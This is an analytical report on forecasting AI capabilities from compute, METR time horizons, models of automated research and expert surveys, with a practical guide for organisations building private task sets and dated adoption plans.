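Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly human steps hold back output in software. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human effort to review and release it. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that extreme. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights for code and human effort, is:

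output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H is the human effort in the later steps, both relative to their levels before AI. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. If A rises to 10, output reaches only 1.26, which is also the limit as A grows. If A is 2.8 and the company also raises H to 1.5, output rises to 1.80. Moving some developers from writing code to reviewing it could therefore add more than a better coding agent would.

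Review became the slow step at the company that He and colleagues studied, as the number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The company coped by using AI for much of the reviewing. The share of changes with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

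These figures imply that the number of changes with a written human comment grew only by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21 / 39), close to the growth in reviewers. If the company had required these comments on the same share of changes as before, and reviewers could not have worked faster, the total number of changes would have grown by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.1. Because the number of developers grew by about half, each developer's output would have risen by roughly a tenth instead of doubling.

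It is hard to say whether that extra scrutiny would have been worth the delay, because reversals did not increase without it. AI reviewers may catch enough of the faults, or the faults may not have appeared yet. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found little sign that AI review makes the volume manageable, although nearly all the developers surveyed had some experience of it and 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded, so the survey can't show how much worse the load would be without it.

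The cap can rise as agents take over later steps. Demirer and colleagues' estimates suggest that autocomplete affected only the writing of code, while newer agents also help at later stages. They estimate that autocomplete increased commits by 40%, and that the cumulative increase reached 140% with the second generation of tools and 180% with the third. The increase in releases was smaller, at 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all three generations. On this evidence, a software company that expects another large jump in coding ability should plan for a much smaller rise in finished products, unless it also adds reviewers or decides which changes can be released without human review.

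## Forecasts from compute, models and expert judgement, and how they have fared

Test scores, company logs and productivity studies describe agents that already exist. To predict when a future capability will arrive, some forecasters track the chips, money and other inputs used to build AI models. Others extend a past trend in results, build a model of AI research, or ask experts. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to compare these forecasts with what happened.

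### Inputs as early signals

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Inference means running the finished model for users. Training and inference both need data centres, and the largest take about two years to build, so outsiders can estimate part of the supply of computing power well in advance. For example, Meta's Hyperion site should have about 2.5 times the capacity of today's largest known AI data centre by January 2028.

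The table gives current growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The figures for running agents and for the two companies' spending come from separate research that Epoch AI published in November.

| Input | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
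| Capacity for running agents | 4.6 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |

The training figures are consistent with each other. If developers spend 3.5 times as much and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, training compute grows by a factor of 5.2.

That pace will be hard to keep up, because the supply of new chips grows only half as fast. If both rates continued, the largest training run's share of new chips would double each year, for example from 3% of a quarter's chips to 48% four years later. Developers can spread the computation over a longer training run, but only up to a point.

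Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that the largest cloud companies were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They also cited an estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If so, labs increasingly have to choose between using their computing capacity to serve customers and using it for research.

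More money can't quickly remove every limit on compute. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 cites delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable. A planner who follows compute should therefore track both new spending and delays to new capacity.

### From compute to capability

More training compute has consistently produced better models, but better algorithms and data also let developers reach the same ability with less of it. Forecasters combine the two:

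effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, with a range from tenfold to 250-fold. A capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would be three years away at the slow end of that range and 15 months at the fast end.

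The interval is so wide because labs rarely disclose how much compute they use, and benchmarks saturate before anyone can measure a long trend. The estimate also depends on the method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked for the models that reached each score on the Intelligence Index with the least compute, and its headline figure depends on subjective weights for the scores.

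Software gains may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more at larger scales. If this is right, a lab that stopped scaling up would also lose much of its software progress.

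This evidence is suggestive at best. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that software efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. METR's horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown exponentially for years. Together these assumptions imply:

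growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share a design but differ in size. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

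OpenAI projects that compute will grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. If so, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend implies.

Those delays assume the old seven-month doubling time. A faster scenario starts with a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability in September 2026, which doubles every 3.6 months until January 2028 and half as fast after that. Agents would pass the one-month mark in 2027, before the slowdown. The slowdown would delay a one-year task (2,000 hours) at 50% reliability by about four months, from May to September 2028. At 80% reliability, where the horizon starts at eight hours, the delay would be about 13 months, to early 2030. Harder tasks and higher reliability are delayed most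 because agents have further to go when the slowdown begins.

The theory does not allow for AI that speeds up research without more compute, because it treats compute as the only bottleneck in finding better algorithms. Including human researchers as an input gives the same result if their numbers grow at a similar rate to compute. Anyone who expects automated researchers to make up for scarce chips will reject the forecast because of its assumption about compute.

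### Extending the trend

Extrapolation requires no theory of causes, and anyone can test it by withholding recent data and predicting it from the rest. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted METR's trend to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared its predictions with the eight frontier models METR measured later. All eight had longer 50% horizons than predicted, with a median of 3.6 times the prediction.

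A factor of 3.6 is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months at the 129-day doubling time that Malo and colleagues find for all models since 2023. That is a large error for a forecast of little more than a year. The eight misses are not independent, because once growth had sped up, every later model was bound to fall above the old trend line. Changes in METR's mix of tasks may also have contributed to the error.

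Extending the fits forward gives these dates for tasks in METR's suite:

| Milestone | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One working week, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| One working month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| One working month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| One working year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

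AI has already reached the one-week milestone. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a working week. The date forecast by the faster trend was therefore about three months too late, and the date forecast by the slower one more than a year too late, although METR's new measurement includes different tasks.

For the one-month milestone at 50%, Malo and colleagues give a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The range accounts for uncertainty from which models were in the sample but not for uncertainty in METR's tasks, so it is too narrow. They call the dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will replace the software they buy.

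### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project tries to model how AI may speed up its own development, which extrapolation leaves out. Its model first projects effective compute, then sets the amount needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, AI gradually takes over research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Faster research raises effective compute, which speeds up research again. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, and the model produces many possible futures.

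The model originally used METR's time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" in this method: nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to indicate an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree about how sharply horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows.

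In August they therefore added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. The weak point is the starting value, because engineers' estimates of their own speed have been unreliable.

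The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing that scenario. Around the end of 2025, his median for a different milestone, the automated coder, was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

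### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic then caused a much bigger shift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

A lab would need more than a 1.7-fold rise in its staff's productivity to get this result, because research also depends on compute. All the update's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a lab would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

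They compared several ways of dating the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

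The dates agree closely, but they are based on overlapping evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic, so an error there could shift most of them together.

The February 2027 result relies on the model being right and the observation being accurate. The model gave under 4% to what happened, so it may be wrong, and the few futures left after filtering come from its fast extreme. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. METR's figure is also uncertain. At the low end of its range, a total speed-up of 1.3, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.24.

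Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their analysis of why the old model failed is "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed. He argues that progress in automating AI research is weak evidence about progress in other fields, where AI may have to wait for data from the outside world. Anyone who expected that bottleneck before METR's report has no reason to stop expecting it now. He also thinks more compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. This is plausible because the company's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and it would mean that AI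 contributed less to the acceleration.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the supply of chips or of researchers limits progress. If chips are the limit, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, automated researchers would soon lack the compute to run more experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate with a fixed amount of compute.

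### Expert judgement

Other well-known figures also changed their forecasts in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. The changed forecasts add little independent evidence, since these people were reacting to the same METR report.

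Large surveys give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. Respondents put the full automation of human labour at 2116.

The 2047 figure appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers behind it date from 2023, before the first reasoning models. Answers also shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded. It would be hard to base a three-year plan on them. Sarma and colleagues complain more broadly that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose probabilities deserve trust.

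### Forecasts that were too slow

The best-known recent example is Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast that the frontier 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case growth was speeding up. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40, her 80th percentile.

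Cotra's January forecast was probably too low, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite. The new forecast is still open and may turn out to be too high. METR has published no horizon for Claude Fable 5.2, and the rough estimate of 80 hours from its ECI score could be off by a factor of two.

*Think Fast* measured how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, and forecast that this limit would pass seven minutes by 2028. A follow-up test in September 2026 found that GPT-6 Astra's limit was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

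That estimate is imprecise because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours. It fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, and to nine minutes when they left out the saturated sets. All three results are above seven minutes, so the forecast was too slow, though the size of the error is unknown.

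### Forecasts that were too fast

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might develop. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later, so the scenario is best scored as a fast case.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Respondents to a separate survey on AI in 2025 also overestimated the best score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%.

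Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The figure depends on the averaging method, since taking each prediction separately had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The survey's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

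Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, objected that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, the speed-up of software research was only 17% of what it had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, a better sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. By November the group estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. The same forecast can therefore look too fast or too slow, depending on what is measured and when.

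Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced eight-hour time horizons by August. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than in the past. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours.

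### What the errors have in common

The table collects the forecasts with a clear enough outcome to score.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | under 1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | too fast |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | too fast |
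| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly too slow |
| Time horizon, August 2025 (Greenblatt's fast case) | 8 hours | 2 h 17 min | too fast |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra, January) | 24 hours | about 40 hours by September | too slow |
| Horizon without written reasoning, 2028 (*Think Fast*) | over 7 minutes | 15–40 minutes in 2026 | too slow |
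| Speed-up from AI of at least 1.7, November 2026 (AI Futures Project) | under 4% likely | about 1.7, by METR's estimate | too slow |

Epoch AI's spending forecast, made in February for a quarter that had already begun, was by far the most accurate. Companies announce budgets and order equipment ahead of time, so spending is easier to predict than what it will achieve.

Forecasts of time horizons usually go wrong by misjudging the growth rate. If two forecasters start from the same model but assume doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months, their forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two.

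The errors look smaller in calendar time. Interpolating between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that the frontier passed 24 hours around June 2026, about six months earlier than Cotra forecast. The frontier passed eight hours in early 2026, about six months later than in Greenblatt's fast case. A six-month error is small relative to a five-year contract, but it was more than half of the period Cotra's forecast covered.

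Both incorrect forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were about scores near the benchmark's ceiling, where the remaining tasks are the hardest and some have faulty tests. A forecast that a score will rise from 72% to 85% can therefore fail even if models are improving as fast as expected. Time horizons don't have this problem until the test suite runs out of long tasks.

Cotra's January forecast, the back-test and the AI Futures Project's 4% all missed the faster growth of 2025 and 2026, so they are closer to one error than three. They don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI or that every date should be brought forward. In August 2025, a reader who saw only the SWE-bench results and Greenblatt's fast case could have concluded that forecasters overestimate AI, shortly before growth sped up and proved them wrong.

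Published misses are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about a forecast when the result surprised them. Lifland and Kokotajlo's method is better, since they scored every numerical prediction *AI 2027* made for 2025, including those that came true. An organisation can do the same with its own forecasts if it records each one with a date and a range before the result is known.

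## Choosing indicators and turning them into a dated plan

Three or four AI indicators are enough for planning if the organisation checks them every few months and has written down what work it wants done. The organisation can then make a dated forecast and correct it as results come in.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator should be relevant to the decision. A planner can test this by asking what result would change the plan. The company with the accounts would not change its plan if an AI set a new record in mathematics, but it would if an agent reconciled the books to its auditor's satisfaction.

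The indicator also needs room to rise. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, many frontier models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the test barely separates them.

Frequent updates matter because AI changes within a budget year. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s. Early in 2026, for example, their own report listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models were well below experts, but by September Epoch AI had declared its hardest tier saturated.

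A good indicator is hard to game. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard where people vote for the better answer, but released a substantially different version to customers. Faulty questions also make a test easier to game, because a wrong answer key penalises a model that reasons correctly and rewards one that has memorised the key. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions on every test it lists, from 2% of one mathematics benchmark to 42% of another, GSM8K.

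Finally, the measurement should come from someone without a stake in the result. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

### Seven indicators compared

No indicator in this table meets all five criteria. The records closest to real work come mostly from companies that sell agents, and the independent measures are less like any particular job.

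| Indicator | Strengths | Weaknesses | Leads or trails real use | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Independent; measured in hours of work | Long tasks are expensive to add; METR skips some models | Leads | Newcomers' hours on tidy tasks look like staff hours on real jobs |
| ECI | Broad; often covers new models within days | Points don't translate into jobs; some scores come from developers | Leads | Adding coding tests can lift models that are good at coding |
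| Open-weight lag | Bears directly on security of supply | Swings with each release | Trails the closed frontier, leads cheap use | Public tests make it look shorter |
| Unaided success rate | Covers real delegated work | Companies measure their own products | Matches use inside labs, leads use elsewhere | Rises when staff delegate easier jobs |
| Accepted finished work | Closest to an employer's decision; hard to game | Slow and costly; small samples | Leads slightly | Stays near zero for a long time, then climbs fast |
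| Price per completed task | Bears directly on the budget | Few organisations publish it | Trails capability, leads wide use | Token prices omit checking and failed attempts |
| Compute | Cannot saturate; partly visible two years ahead | Weak link to any particular job | Leads by the most | Labs may use new chips to serve customers instead of training models |

Sarma and colleagues rate signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by how well they predict dates. By that standard, they rate compute and capital investment as highly robust signals and predictions of specific dates as poor ones. A planner who followed only compute would have a reliable measure but little idea what it meant for a particular kind of work, such as bookkeeping.

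foxphilip suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a policymaker who can follow only one indicator should arguably choose METR's. Sarma and colleagues prefer several imperfect signals, which is safer for anyone who has a specific job in mind. But the signals should come from different kinds of evidence, since time horizons and the ECI may be distorted in the same way.

The company with the accounts could follow three indicators: the share of its test jobs on which it would accept an agent's work, the full cost of each job, and METR's doubling time. It needs to follow the open-weight lag only if it is unwilling to depend on a supplier. A ministry that plans for many employers has no single set of jobs to test, so it would rely more on published success rates and studies of finished work.

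### Stating the need without a model name

A usable statement of need covers five things. The table shows an example statement for the part of the accounting migration in which the agent must find out why the old and new totals disagree.

| Term | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| Task length | The work takes the company's own accountant eight hours |
| Success rate | The head of finance accepts 80% of jobs as delivered, and nobody helps the agent along the way |
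| Checkability | A program compares the totals, and a person can check the explanations in one hour |
| Cost | At most $250 a job, including checks and the repair of failures |
| Access | Two suppliers sell it, keep the data in Canada and give 60 days' notice of retirement; or the model is open-weight |

The first line specifies who would take eight hours, because a newcomer might need a week or more. Because of the third line, a job may need two forecasts. If nobody can check the explanations in an hour, the company should forecast them separately from the arithmetic.

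The cost limit needs a calculation. Suppose a run costs $40, the accountant's time costs $80 an hour, and the accountant redoes every rejected job from scratch:

cost per job = run + check + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing it by hand

At 80% success this is $40 + $80 + 0.2 × $640 = $248, compared with $640 by hand.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. If a fall of that size brought the cost of the run down to $1, the company would still pay $209 a job. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% at the old price would bring the cost per job down to $184, saving the company more than the 40-fold fall in price would.

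### Building a private set of tasks

Published tests can't show how an agent will do on a company's own work, so the company should keep a set of its past jobs and have agents redo them. Past jobs are easy to collect because the company has already paid for the work and someone has accepted the result. For each job, the company needs the original request, the files available at the time, the hours the work took and a short list of what a reviewer would require.

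Staff should draw the jobs at random from the records, because the ones they find memorable will probably be unusually hard or unusually neat. They should also label each job by kind, since OpenAI's agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring as at writing code that serves models. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. An accounts department could use similar labels.

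The company should tune its scaffold on one small set of jobs and measure the result on a separate, larger set, as METR does. If the company adjusts its instructions to the agent until the agent passes the test jobs, the score will overstate how well the agent will do on new jobs.

The jobs must also stay private, or later models may train on them. When METR tests an open-weight model on its private tasks, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data and runs the model correctly. A company that can't find such a host, or whose files contain salaries, can either run a smaller open-weight model on its own hardware or replace the names and amounts in its files before the test.

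Reviewers should judge the agent's work alongside work by people, without knowing which is which. Otherwise the company might blame the agent for the reviewers' inconsistency. Reviewers in METR's study of code changes were considerably inconsistent.

Each time a strong new model comes out, the company reruns the set on it and on the best open-weight model it is allowed to use. When an open-weight model matches an earlier closed model's score, the company learns how long open-weight models lag on its own work, which may differ from any published lag.

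The company can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun it each time as a check on the test itself. Its score should stay about the same. If the score jumps, the scaffold or the reviewers have changed, and the apparent progress of the other models is suspect. A closed model can't serve this purpose for long because its maker will retire it.

The company should also add jobs from the past few months to the set. This guards against leaks, since a model can't have trained on work done after its training ended. The company should stop running jobs that every model passes, but keep counting them as passed.

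A pass rate still doesn't measure how much an agent helps someone who works with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two models, so it didn't need people willing to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model.

Each participant had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison covers one task with an easily measured outcome, so it provides little evidence about accounting. But a company considering a more expensive model could use the same design to compare it with the one its staff already use.

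### How many tasks are enough

A test with fewer than 50 tasks is rarely enough to base a decision to buy on, and 100 is a better target. The table assumes that tasks are independent and that the agent tries each one once. The margin is the 95% range when the agent's true success rate is 80%. The last column gives the number of accepted jobs that an agent with a true rate of 80% would reach less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the true rate is above 80%.

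| Tasks | Margin | Accepted jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 20 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 45 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 87 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 170 |

With only 20 tasks, an agent would need a perfect record to show that its true success rate is above 80%. A set that small can still show that an agent falls short, since one with a true rate of 80% would pass 12 or fewer tasks only about 3% of the time.

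Organisations that publish such measurements use similar sample sizes. OpenAI's September chart of success rates leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. METR uses more than 100 tasks. A company that wants a time horizon as well as a pass rate could put 25 tasks in each of four task-length bands. The agent must fail often in some of those bands, or the company can't locate where success drops.

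Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third and passes the rest half the time, roughly as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks. Running 100 such tasks six times each takes 600 runs, but it measures the agent's success rate only as precisely as running 138 different tasks once. A few repeats still help show whether a failed job is worth retrying.

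When the company compares two models, it should give both the same tasks. Suppose the old model passes 60 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 75. The new model passes 20 tasks that the old one failed, and fails five that the old one passed. The gain is 15 points, with a margin of error of about nine. If each model were given a different set of 100 tasks, the margin would be about 13 points, and the same gain would be much less convincing.

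### Working out the wait

Once the company knows its need and its starting point, it can estimate the wait:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(needed horizon ÷ present horizon) + open-weight lag

The lag is zero if a closed model is acceptable. Both horizons must refer to the same success rate, the same kind of work and the same people's hours.

A planner may need AI that can complete eight-hour jobs without help at 80% success. OpenAI's October records imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real work. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, it would reach eight hours in about 18 months, in April 2028. If it doubles every five months, as OpenAI's 50% horizon did, it would take about 24 months, until October 2028.

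The same records also support a much later date. The fitted 80% horizon grew from 12.7 to 16.4 minutes between March and October, a rate of one doubling about every 19 months. At that rate, the wait would last more than seven years, until 2034.

That last result is fragile. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been four percentage points lower, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 32 minutes. The doubling time would then be just over five months and the wait 21 months, more than five years shorter. The slow case belongs in the plan because nobody has ruled it out, but not as the central forecast.

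The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. METR's one-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra suggests an 80% horizon of about eight hours, so a planner who used METR's estimate unadjusted would conclude that the agent they are waiting for is already on sale. The table shows how long the wait would be from several starting points.

| Starting point | Present 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 5 months each |
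|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's records | 16 min | 4.9 | 18 months | 24 months |
| OpenAI's records, if 20% of tasks were impossible | 44 min | 3.4 | 12 months | 17 months |
| METR's horizon, divided by 18 | 27 min | 4.2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| METR's horizon, divided by 5 | 96 min | 2.3 | 8 months | 12 months |
| METR's horizon, unconverted | 8 h | 0 | none | none |

Dividing by five and by 18 converts newcomers' hours into the hours of someone who knows the work, and removes most of the apparent conflict between a wait of zero and a wait of 18 months. Neither source measured accounting. The company should replace all these starting points with its own as soon as it has test results, but it should keep METR's doubling time, because two or three company measurements would be too noisy to estimate one.

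foxphilip advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than the current point on it, and notes that it hardly matters whether a horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is true of such a small difference, which is worth about six weeks at the latest rate. But the advice fails for larger gaps. foxphilip's own extrapolation put week-long tasks in 2028, when the newest horizon was 12 hours. Starting from those 12 hours, even the old seven-month doubling time would have reached 40 hours in about February 2027. GPT-6 Astra got there in September 2026.

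Some doublings may also be easier than others. Given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, the step from 16 to 30 minutes could take almost no time, which would shorten the wait by three to five months. However, if OpenAI's 16 minutes measure how long the work takes someone who knows the code, they correspond to more than an hour on METR's scale. In that case, progress is already past the flat stretch, which would no longer shorten the wait.

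If the company insists on open weights, it should add seven to ten months to the forecast for long work like this. The central range of April to October 2028 then becomes November 2028 to August 2029. The company's own preparation will add further delay unless it starts before the agent arrives. If it needs nine months to train reviewers, connect the software and agree a contract, it must start in July 2027 to be ready in April 2028.

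### Scenarios and checkpoints

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to optimise around a single date. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how likely each one is. According to foxphilip, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that capabilities were advancing faster than people could track them, which is another reason to plan for several dates.

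Scenarios are most useful if the planner can tell fairly early which one is happening. The three growth rates above lead to different predictions for October 2027, assuming the 16-minute start and the slope of OpenAI's October curve.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon in October 2027 | Success on eight-hour jobs in October 2027 | 80% success on eight-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 h 41 min | 66% | April 2028 |
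| 5 months | 1 h 24 min | 56% | October 2028 |
| 19 months | 25 min | 36% | 2034 |

The same curve gives about 30% success on eight-hour jobs in October 2026. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about ten percentage points. One test in October 2027 would therefore distinguish the slow scenario from the other two, but might not separate the two faster ones from each other. That is enough for many decisions, since the faster scenarios are only six months apart. A company whose first test gives a different success rate should recalculate the table from that rate.

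### Triggers for review and for action

Planners can decide in advance what results will make them act. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as an AI system completing multi-week software projects on its own or AI automating more than half of AI research.

However, they are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated hard benchmarks, but no single milestone has produced a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are difficult to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once a system crosses them. Even the condition in their own first example is open to dispute. Someone could argue that agents met it when they wrote a C compiler, and someone else could argue that the compiler doesn't count because the agents worked from a very precise specification.

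A company can avoid much of this trouble because it controls the test. It might set these triggers for its eight-hour jobs:

- If reviewers accept 50 of 100, the head of finance starts training staff to check agents' work and asks suppliers for terms.
- If reviewers accept 87 of 100, the company repeats the test on fresh jobs and buys if the agent passes again.
- If no agent passes 40 of 100 by October 2027, the company renews its present arrangements for two years.

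The repeat test guards against luck. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% has nearly a 5% chance of passing at least 87 of 100. If the company tests six such agents over a year, the chance that at least one reaches 87 is about 25%.

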